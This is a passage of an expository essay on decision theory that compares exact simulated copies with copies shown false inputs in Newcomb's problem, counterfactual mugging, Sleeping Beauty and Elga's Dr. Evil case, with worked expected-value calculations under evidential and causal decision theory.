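# Spoofed inputs and simulated copies in decision problems

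## The decision problems and the two kinds of copy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Several of its best-known problems contain a Predictor (usually called Omega in online forums), a being or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. One way to forecast the choice is to run a copy of the agent and watch what it does. The copy may receive the same inputs as the agent, or the Predictor may show it something false, such as a full box that does not exist or a coin result that did not occur.

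False displays are a problem for an agent that believes what it sees, because its copy believes them too, and the Predictor pays the agent according to what the copy does. Decision theorists have proposed two remedies. The agent can choose a policy before seeing anything and stick to it, or it can doubt that the display is real.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the oldest of these problems in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A Predictor has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines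 a Predictor that has played a thousand such games without a mistake and has already left to play the next one, so the agent can no longer alter the contents.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of each act would be. It weights every outcome by its probability given the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Here s runs over the possible states of the world, and U(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the calculation for an agent who is 95% confident in the forecast. One-boxing comes to 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the Predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

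Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about. The states must now be facts that the act has no power to change, and their probabilities no longer depend on the act:

C(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

Suppose the agent thinks the million is there with probability q. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

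Two-boxers like to add a friend to the story who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend hopes the agent will take both boxes. Two-boxers argue that the agent can work this out without hearing from the friend, and so should take both. One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million, while nearly everyone who took two went home with a thousand. The usual reply is that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying the more expensive ticket did not make them richer.

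Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and suggests that this is because the Predictor's method is left vague. A Predictor could get moderately good results by sorting people into categories and looking up how others in the same category chose, and Neal thinks two-boxing is right in that case. But a person's choice can depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil lead, and Neal sees no way to reach an accuracy like 99.99% except by simulating the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room and the pencil. On that view, taking the traditional story's near-perfect Predictor seriously means accepting that the problem includes a simulated copy of the person choosing.

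### Inputs and policies

An agent's input is everything it observes or hears before it chooses. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every possible input. Newcomb's problem, as just described, has only one input, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. With two possible inputs and two acts, there are four policies, not counting those that randomise.

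The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before any input arrives. If P(w) is the prior probability of a world w, and u(w, π) is what an agent with policy π gets in that world, then this policy maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · u(w, π)

In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is to one-box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that with a Predictor that is right only 75% of the time, one-boxing earns $750,000 on average and two-boxing earns $251,000.

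A CDT agent may plan to take both boxes even before any input arrives. Suppose the Predictor made its forecast from the agent's DNA at birth. An agent who considers the problem at any later age will plan to take both, because the plan comes too late to affect the forecast. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating policies as EDT does. They condition on the policy and let the forecast vary with it, however early the Predictor made it. From here on, "ex ante optimal" means optimal when policies are evaluated this way.

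Evaluating policies and evaluating acts favor different choices in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem introduced by Nesov (2009). The Predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when the Predictor asks for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But by the time the Predictor asks, paying only loses the agent $100.

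### Beliefs about where one is

When a Predictor runs a copy on the agent's own input, the agent can't tell from that input whether it is the copy. The copy can't be allowed to tell either, because a simulation that knew it was one would no longer serve its purpose, as Treutlein (2017) remarks in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is in the world. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs, and they mostly debate the question using a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, which Adam Elga brought to their attention in 2000.

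Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday's waking. Beauty knows the whole plan, but all the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

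Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the experimenters repeat the procedure many times, about a third of the wakings follow heads, and Beauty has no reason to think this waking is special.

Each answer is an instance of a more general rule. Thirders apply the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights each possible world by the expected number of observers in it who have one's present input. Write o for the input and N(w, o) for that number:

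P(w | o) = P(w) · N(w, o) / Σ P(v) · N(v, o)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible worlds v. For Beauty, heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2, so heads is half as likely as tails. Cooper and colleagues state the same rule for positions within a world, which they call Generalised Thirding. An agent's credence that it is at position s equals the expected number of times it will be at s, divided by the expected total number of positions it will occupy. Beauty has three positions (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails). The expected number of times she will be at each is 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

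The self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves each world its prior probability and shares that probability out evenly among the observers there who belong to some chosen reference class. If R(w) is the size of the class in world w, then

P(w | o) = P(w) · [N(w, o) / R(w)] / Σ P(v) · [N(v, o) / R(v)]

If the class consists of Beauty's own wakings, all of them share her input. N therefore equals R in both worlds, so the fractions equal 1 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

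That result depends heavily on the choice of class. If the class also includes a thousand bystanders who exist however the coin lands and know that they are not Beauty, the fraction for heads becomes 1/1,001 and the fraction for tails 2/1,002. The probability of heads then drops to just over a third. So SSA makes Beauty a halfer only if the class is narrow. The forum essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* therefore treats SSA with a minimal class and SSA with a maximal class as separate rules, and argues that the maximal version and SIA both have grounds independent of decision theory.

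A Predictor can recreate Sleeping Beauty's situation without an amnesia drug. Cooper and colleagues' 75% Predictor flips a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. The agent therefore faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails, counting the copy's turn. A halfer assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the copy, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

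### Exact copies and spoofed inputs

An exact copy is a run of the agent's decision procedure on the same input that the real agent receives. A spoofed input is one that misreports the copy's world, so that the Predictor tests the copy on something the real agent there may never see. The two kinds of problem differ in what the payoff depends on:

- In an exact-copy problem, the payoff in a world depends only on what the policy does with the input that the real agent receives there.
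- In a spoofed-input problem, the payoff in at least one world depends on what the policy does with some other input.

Suppose everything outside the agent's control, such as how the coin lands, is held fixed, and the real agent receives some input under its current policy. The problem has a spoofed input if changing the policy's response to a different input, while keeping its response to this one, can change the payoff. For deterministic policies, a problem is an exact-copy problem when u(w, π) = u(w, π′) for every world w and every pair of policies π and π′ that respond alike to the input the real agent receives in w under π.

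Newcomb's problem with an opaque box passes trivially because there is no second input to tamper with. Counterfactual mugging fails. When the coin falls heads, the real agent never receives a request for money, yet switching its response to such a request from "refuse" to "pay" raises its payoff from nothing to $10,000.

The remaining standard example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In the version used here, the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the big box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. It makes this forecast by showing a full box to a copy of the agent. An agent who always takes both boxes finds the big box empty and leaves with $1,000. If the agent would instead take only the big box on seeing it full, a situation it never faced, then with no other change it would find the box full and leave with $1,000,000.

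| Problem | What the real agent sees | What the copy sees | What is false for the copy | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | $1,000, a closed box, and a statement that the Predictor has already filled the boxes | The same | The statement: the Predictor is still waiting for the copy's choice | Exact copy |
| Newcomb, transparent box | $1,000, and a second box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | The million, which the Predictor has not put into any real box and may never put there | Spoofed input |
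| Counterfactual mugging | After tails, a report of tails and a request for $100. After heads, $10,000 or nothing, and no request | A report of tails and a request for $100 | The report of tails, whenever the coin really fell heads | Spoofed input |

The first row may look wrong, because the copy hears something false there as well, yet the problem counts as an exact-copy problem. The forum post *Omega lies* argues that a supposedly trustworthy Predictor deceives the copy in both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, "to a greater or lesser extent", and that the usual reasoning works only because the copy believes what it hears. Neal encounters the same difficulty when participants know that the Predictor works by simulation. They cannot be sure whether it has filled the real boxes yet, so one could object that they are no longer in the problem as Nozick posed it.

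The falsehood in the opaque case is mild, though, because the real agent gets the same statement, so the Predictor still learns how the agent responds to the input it will actually get. The Predictor could even drop the lie. A reader of *Omega lies* suggested that it truthfully tell both the copy and the real agent that either this is a simulation to gauge their response or this is reality and the prediction has been made. This would not change the real agent's payoffs. Another reader objected that this is the same problem only for a copy that cares about the real agent's money and not about its own, which seems right. So a false statement to the copy is not enough to separate the two kinds of problem, which differ in whether the payoff depends on an input that the real agent does not get.

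Classifying the problems by their payoffs also avoids a couple of arguments that are hard to settle. One reply to *Omega lies* was that the Predictor doesn't lie in counterfactual mugging either, because the simulated coin did come up tails and the Predictor is talking about that coin, not the real one. That may be true, but the real agent's $10,000 still depends on what its policy does with a report of tails in a world where the real coin fell heads. Others pointed out that a Predictor might make its forecast without simulating anyone, much as a person can tell roughly where a cannonball will land without building a cannon. Then there is no copy to deceive, but the payoff depends on the same hypothetical response, so the test classifies the problem the same way.

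"Exact" here describes the copy's input, not the quality of the simulation. Neal notes that quantum mechanics forbids a perfect duplicate of a human being, while a program on a digital computer is easy to duplicate. A slightly unreliable copy of a person counts as exact if it gets the same input as the person, but a flawless copy of a program doesn't count if its input is doctored.

The distinction is useful, but academic papers have no standard name for it. Cooper and colleagues come closest, separating "exact copies", which have all the same observations as the agent, from "decision theoretic copies", which act as the agent would in all relevant situations. Their main model does not attach observations to situations, so it cannot distinguish the two. "Spoofed" is a term from forums. The post *Doubts about Updatelessness* uses it for a stranger case, a mugging that depends on a distant digit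 of a mathematical constant instead of a coin flip. To imagine a different digit, the Predictor must also imagine the agent calculating a different digit, and the post calls that imagined calculation spoofed. The post also separates the facts that the Predictor's counterfactual changes from those it leaves unchanged.

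## Exact copies and doubt about which one you are, 1969 to 2006

### Twins in separate rooms

Another person can serve as a copy of the agent if the two are similar enough. Nozick's 1969 paper presenting Newcomb's problem also describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams 1975) describes the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem in which each prisoner can predict the other. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the two problems are the same and rewrites the payoffs to make this obvious.

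In Lewis's version, two prisoners sit in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000. Leaving the money is cooperating, and taking it is defecting. One prisoner's winnings look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

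Lewis gets from here to Newcomb's problem by removing details that make no difference to the choice. The forecast doesn't have to come first, as long as the agent's choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, provided the million depends on some process that could be used to predict the agent's choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, and it might even be beads on an abacus, but the most readily available one is the other prisoner.

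Now suppose the prisoners are twins who reason alike and have just heard the same offer. If p is the probability that they choose alike, EDT values the two acts at

V(cooperate) = p × 1,000,000

V(defect) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

For perfect twins p is 1, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. EDT recommends cooperating whenever p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two theories can therefore still disagree when the other prisoner is a very poor replica.

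CDT treats the twin's choice as fixed, and defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects. Its twin does too, and each gets $1,000. Heighn notes in the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the twin version that a CDT agent does poorly here. Lewis would still defect, no matter how certain it was that the prisoners would decide alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the principle behind this is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not just evidence of one.

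Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to see the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe whose other half contains an exact double of you. If you want a bird killed over there, you need only throw a stone at one here, because your double is bound to throw too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causing for getting things done. But a CDT agent can accept everything in the story and still defect against a twin, because your throw does not cause the double's.

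### Aaronson's Predictor

Lewis and Leslie assume that the agent knows which of the two it is. Aaronson (2005), in the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, questions that assumption. Aaronson, a computer scientist, wanted a way to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. The post starts by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. Aaronson holds that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

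Aaronson argues that the Predictor has to model the whole person, even though it only has to forecast a choice between two options. In Aaronson's example, someone dithering in front of the boxes remembers a summer-camp counselor who objected to candy bars hidden under the bed. To test the Predictor, the person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A Predictor that forecasts this choice reliably has to know about the camp, the counselor and the candy. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about the person.

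Aaronson argues that the Predictor must be running a copy of the person at the boxes, who therefore can't tell whether they are the original or the copy. Pinching oneself doesn't help, because the copy does the same. He concludes that the person should take only the opaque box, since their choice may be the one that decides whether the Predictor fills it.

Tossing a coin doesn't get around the problem either. If the person takes one box with probability p, so does the copy, and the Predictor can fill the opaque box with probability p. The expected payoff is then

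1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. Aaronson gave the same answer to a reader who expected quantum randomness to make the copy choose differently from the original. The copy only has to have the right probabilities.

Other readers doubted that the task was you-complete. One suggested that the Predictor might need to simulate only a small part of the brain, and another that people have too little computing power to base a choice on an arbitrary part of their experience. Aaronson then settled for the weaker claim that the Predictor has to reproduce whatever might affect the choice, which creates a second instance of the person at least at the moment of choosing. That seems to be enough for the argument, because the person only has to doubt which instance they are at that moment. The argument would not apply to a Predictor that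 ran no copy. One reader pointed out that if Aaronson became famous, the Predictor might not need a copy, because it could just check who had accepted his solution.

The economist Robin Hanson considered this just a standard case of time inconsistency. He argued that a person at the boxes is better off taking both, but that just before the Predictor collects its last data, the same person is better off being someone who will take one. Aaronson replied that the problem is strange because it makes those two moments identical. They are identical for the copy, because its choice is the last piece of data.

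### Neal's version

Neal had made the argument about twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and he published a version in 2006. In it, he spells out assumptions that are implicit in Aaronson's definition of "you". One is functionalism, the view that anything that carries out the right mental processes has a mind, whatever it is made of. If that is true, a detailed enough simulation of a person is another conscious being, and the person choosing cannot know that they are not that being. Neal also assumes that the copy wants the real person to have the money, or that the money was going to charity anyway. Taking one box may then cause the real person to get $1 million, and at worst it costs them $1,000.

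Neal thinks this also answers the objection that a friend who can see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes. If the Predictor simulates the person without the friend, no friend is there to give advice. Neal says a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend taking one box. That seems right for a friend who might also be part of the simulation, but a friend who somehow knew that the room was real would still recommend taking both.

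The Predictor can make mistakes without undermining the argument, depending on what causes them. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes mixes up the results of an accurate simulation. These errors don't depend on who is playing, so they give no participant a reason to expect a wrong prediction. But if the simulation tended to go wrong whenever someone thought of a particular argument, a person who had just thought of it could reasonably expect the Predictor to get them wrong.

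### What the doubt is worth to a CDT agent

Cooper and colleagues put numbers on the argument. If the agent is the copy, taking one box causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the agent is real, taking one box means giving up $1,000. An agent that thinks both equally likely finds that one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This is an ordinary CDT calculation. The agent doesn't treat its choice as evidence, and it believes that its act either fills the box or opens it, but isn't sure which. For a perfect Predictor, EDT's margin is $999,000, twice the CDT agent's, because EDT counts the million gained and the thousand lost in full, while the doubtful CDT agent gives each a weight of one half.

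Much less doubt would be enough. If the agent's credence in being the copy is c, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000c > 1,000(1 − c), or c > 1/1,001. An agent who is 99.8% sure of being real should still take one box.

With the 75% Predictor, which runs a copy only if its coin lands tails, the credence itself is in dispute. Halfers split tails' probability of 1/2 equally between the copy and the real agent, which gives their 1/4. Thirders split 2/3, which gives their 1/3. The advantage of one-boxing is then

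Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Both take one box, but they agree only because the prize is so large. Suppose the Predictor offers $2,500 instead of the million. A policy of one-boxing earns 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. The thirder still calculates that one-boxing is better, by about $167, but the halfer calculates that it is worse by $125. A halfer who follows CDT therefore takes both boxes and earns less on average. The thirder agrees with the best policy, as a general theorem about CDT and SIA predicts.

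Cooper and colleagues extend the method to twins who are not quite identical. Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug in between that stops her from remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. She is also the more indecisive twin. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

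F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can get the same curve by supposing that Theodora runs three copies of her, and that Theodora then does what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. With three copies for each of Theodora's two decisions, plus the real Dorothea, there are seven positions Dorothea could be in. The thirder's rule gives her a probability of 1/7 of being the real Dorothea and 6/7 of being a copy. This makes CDT compatible with the best policy, but it is hard to seriously believe the 6/7 figure, because nobody in the story has simulated Dorothea.

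### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Halfers and thirders disagree about how likely a copy is to exist, but both divide their credence equally among the copies within a world. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) defends that equal division with a story that has no Predictor.

Dr. Evil is on his moon base, about to destroy the Earth, when a message arrives from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

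Elga thinks that once Dr. Evil has read the message, he can't be sure that he is Dr. Evil and not the duplicate, Dup, or that Dup's troubles are not his. He remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, but Dup has the same apparent memories, and Dup's are misleading.

Elga's general principle, INDIFFERENCE, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as one's own. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart from the inside. So the principle doesn't require anyone to take seriously the idea that they are a brain in a vat in some other possible world, however similar that brain's experiences are.

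The argument for it concerns a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Elga argues that when Al wakes up, his credence in heads should be 10% in each of these cases:

1. given what he knows on waking;
2. given also that he is Al;
3. given instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

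In the second and third cases, "heads and Al" makes up 10% of the total, so "tails and Al" must be as probable as "tails and duplicate". Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. It follows from the second case that "heads and Al" is 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al is therefore 50% confident that he is Al (45% plus 5%).

The third case is the controversial one. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. If Al could trust his memories, he could conclude on waking that he was Al and the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would reach the same conclusion after tails, so Al would know in advance that whoever woke up would be confident of heads, however the coin fell. Elga thinks this confidence is clearly wrong, and that whoever wakes has learned nothing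 about the coin.

By INDIFFERENCE, Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is Dup, and Elga concludes that he should surrender. CDT and EDT agree here, because if he is Dup, surrendering causes the Force to treat him well. His reason to surrender is also self-interested, whereas the copy in Newcomb's problem has a causal reason to take one box only if it cares how much money someone else gets.

Elga is not entirely comfortable with this result. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that had his experiences and would be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that it would torture for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil with millions. It seems wrong that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a "brain race".

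### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that Dr. Evil should treat the two possibilities alike, but denies that he should assign each a probability of one half. He bases his objection on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question "Am I Dup?" is more like the one about the attack, and that INDIFFERENCE turns ignorance into a precise guide to action.

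Weatherson prefers to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, so that a proposition can have a range of probabilities. Treating the possibilities alike then requires only that "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" get the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1.

This also gives Weatherson an answer to the coma story. When Al wakes up, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga assumes his credence in heads stays at 10%. Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose neighbor Mack picks his horse in a six-horse race by rolling a die. Jane gives a roll of two a probability of 1/6, but she knows nothing about horses, so she has no precise probability for horse two winning. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won. Her precise 1/6 may become as vague as her opinion about the horse, and Al's 10%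 may become vague for the same reason.

Another objection is that INDIFFERENCE can violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of a countable list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and numbers them in invisible ink. INDIFFERENCE requires Morgan to give every number the same probability of being hers. That probability can only be zero, so the probabilities add up to zero, yet she is certain to have one of the numbers. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity for independent reasons, and Weatherson admits that the objection is not conclusive.

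Weatherson's reply weakens the case for a credence of one half more than the case for one-boxing. If the agent's credence in being the Predictor's copy ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the advantage of one-boxing ranges from $199,200 to $799,800. Only a range that reaches below 1/1,001 leaves the choice open. Philosophers such as Timothy Williamson hold that a person's evidence is whatever the person knows, which allows a more radical objection. On that view, Dr. Evil's evidence might include the fact that he is on the moon, in which case he has no reason to doubt it. Weatherson mentions this view but doesn't rely on it, since Elga would reject it.

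### Two kinds of sceptical hypothesis

Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats. He notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He ought to start wondering whether he is one of these brains, and if there are very many of them, INDIFFERENCE implies that he should be confident he is.

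Elga distinguishes the maintenance man's worry from the usual sceptical worry that nothing exists except a single deluded brain. If that were true, most of what a person believes about the world would be false, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give the idea very little credence even without evidence against it. The maintenance man's worry is consistent with everything he believes about what the world contains, since he may be wrong only about where he is in it.

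Dr. Evil and Aaronson's chooser are in the same position as the maintenance man. The Force's message is true whether Dr. Evil or Dup is reading it. The copy in Newcomb's problem hears that the Predictor has already filled the boxes, which isn't true yet, but that too is a mistake about where and when the copy is. The 75% Predictor adds a doubt about whether a copy exists, but the input doesn't indicate whether one does. In each of these cases, as with the twins, every run has the same input, so an agent that knows there are two runs can doubt only which one it is.

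## Copies that are shown something false, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 the computer scientist Gary Drescher published *Good and Real*, which includes the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, the copy may see a million dollars that the real agent never sees. Twins, Dr. Evil and the person in front of Aaronson's boxes, by contrast, all see exactly what their copies see.

### Drescher's transparent boxes

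Drescher later restated the rules in a forum discussion. The Predictor first simulates the agent, assuming that the large box holds $1,000,000. It then fills the real box or leaves it empty, depending on whether the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that a CDT agent takes both boxes here as well, because the Predictor has left and the agent's choice can no longer change what is in the large box.

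The Predictor tries to predict what the agent would do on seeing the million, and Drescher judges its accuracy by that alone, not by what the agent actually does. Suppose an agent would take just the one box if it were full, but the Predictor leaves it empty anyway, and the agent sensibly takes both. Drescher says the Predictor predicted wrongly, even though the agent took both boxes, because the agent would have left the $1,000 if the million had been there.

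A forum reader thought the problem was incoherent. The reader described a contrary agent, who takes both boxes on seeing the large one full but only the large one on seeing it empty, and argued that the Predictor could not satisfy the conditions with such an agent. Drescher answered that the agent finds the large box empty, takes it and leaves with nothing. This breaks no rule, because an empty box was never supposed to indicate what the agent would do on finding it empty.

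### Which box the copy sees

The reader's complaint succeeds against a looser statement of the problem, in which the Predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box. This rule is enough when the box is opaque, but Arbital points out that with transparent boxes no Predictor can follow it for every possible agent. The contrary agent falsifies the forecast whatever the Predictor does. An agent that takes only the large box if it's full, and both if it's empty, makes either forecast come true, so the rule doesn't determine whether this agent will find the box full or empty.

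Defining the problem requires saying what the copy sees. The forum essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* lists several arrangements. The Predictor could simulate the agent once with each display, or it could start with one display and try the other only if the result conflicts with the first display. The table below compares three simple rules. Under the first two, the Predictor fills the large box if a single copy takes only that box. Under the third, it runs two copies and fills the box only if both do so.

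| On seeing a full box, the agent takes | On seeing an empty box, the agent takes | Copy sees a full box | Copy sees an empty box | One copy sees each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large box | Only the large box | Filled | Filled | Filled |
| Only the large box | Both | Filled | Empty | Empty |
| Both | Only the large box | Empty | Filled | Empty |
| Both | Both | Empty | Empty | Empty |

What the agent ought to do depends on what the copy is shown. Under Drescher's rule, in the first of the three columns, the agent does better by leaving the $1,000 when the million is there. If the copy sees an empty box instead, the contrary agent does best. Its copy turns down the $1,000, so the Predictor fills the real box, and the real agent takes everything and leaves with $1,001,000. Someone who sees a full box and knows only that the Predictor is very accurate therefore doesn't have enough information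 to choose well.

According to the same essay, the Predictor would have to run each display many times to detect agents who randomize, and would need another rule for an agent who usually, but not always, takes one box.

### A coin that could have landed differently

In Drescher's transparent-box problem, an agent who leaves the $1,000 always gets the million if the Predictor is perfect, so the right policy never leaves it worse off. *Good and Real* also describes a "dual-simulation" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the policy Drescher considers right can leave the agent worse off. This version adds a coin toss and a second simulation. The agent sees that the large box is empty and can deduce how the coin landed. Drescher argues that it should still give up the $1,000 and receive nothing, because the same sacrifice would have earned it a larger reward if the coin had landed the other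 way.

Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) has the same structure with fewer parts. Drescher thought it was the better version because it needs only one simulation and the Predictor simply tells the agent how the coin landed. If the Predictor forecasts by simulation, it needs a copy only when the coin lands heads. It tells the copy that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100, then gives the real agent $10,000 only if the copy paid. When the coin lands tails, it asks the real agent for $100, and nothing further happens whatever the agent answers.

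Nesov specified only that the Predictor can compute what the agent would have done, not that it runs a simulation. *Counterfactual Mugging* also rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the Predictor again, so it can't pay to protect its reputation. It learns of the deal only after the toss, so it can't have arranged for a third party to fine it $1,000 for refusing. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of the quantum multiverse. This last condition matters because, as Drescher remarks, the sacrifice is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome really occurs in some branch. The agent would then be paying for a benefit that someone actually receives.

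Josh von Korff also had the idea, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported his example in 2007. In it, a traveler in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day and has to decide how to treat the beggar. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* recognized the example as the same problem.

Nesov's post drew 299 comments. In one of the clearest arguments for paying, the agent imagines the Predictor saying instead that it would have handed over $10,000, but the agent refused a simulated request for $100. Anyone who heard this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays, and the argument goes that someone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when the request comes. The obvious objection is that the coin has landed, so the two scenes are no longer equally likely.

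Drescher objects to this style of argument for another reason. Writing about dispositions in general, he says that unless cultivating a disposition takes the later choice out of the agent's hands, the agent still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes, and having wanted to be a payer isn't one. Drescher instead defends the sacrifice by arguing that the agent should keep using the original probabilities of the coin toss even after learning the result, in everyday decisions as well as exotic ones.

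A few months later, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examined where the probability of one half comes from. Someone who only hears the problem described can reasonably use one half in the calculation, since for them the coin could still land either way. But the agent in the problem has already heard the result from a completely reliable source.

Another reader tried to make paying feel natural with a lottery story. Only two tickets are left, each costs $100, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you and picks the loser. Most people who replied thought you owe Bob his $100, and the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you'll go on living next to Bob, and that he might have handed over the winnings even to someone who wouldn't have paid him back. The second difference seems decisive, because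 unless Bob's generosity depends on a forecast of how you'd respond to a loss, the story lacks the feature that makes counterfactual mugging hard.

Some readers also worried about a reverse Predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If the agent meets this Predictor with probability p and Nesov's otherwise, paying is the better policy when 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, which means p is below about 33%. The worry is reasonable for someone choosing a general policy without knowing which Predictor they will meet. It matters less in the story, where the agent has already met Nesov's Predictor and has no particular reason to believe in the other.

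### Why an EDT agent does well in one case and badly in the other

Once an EDT agent has received an input, it conditions its probabilities on both the input and its act. When the box is opaque, the agent sees a closed box and is told that the Predictor has already acted. It can believe all of this without knowing whether the million is there. Its choice is then evidence about the box's contents, so it takes only that box and gets the million if the Predictor is perfect. Unlike a CDT agent, it can one-box without considering whether it is the copy.

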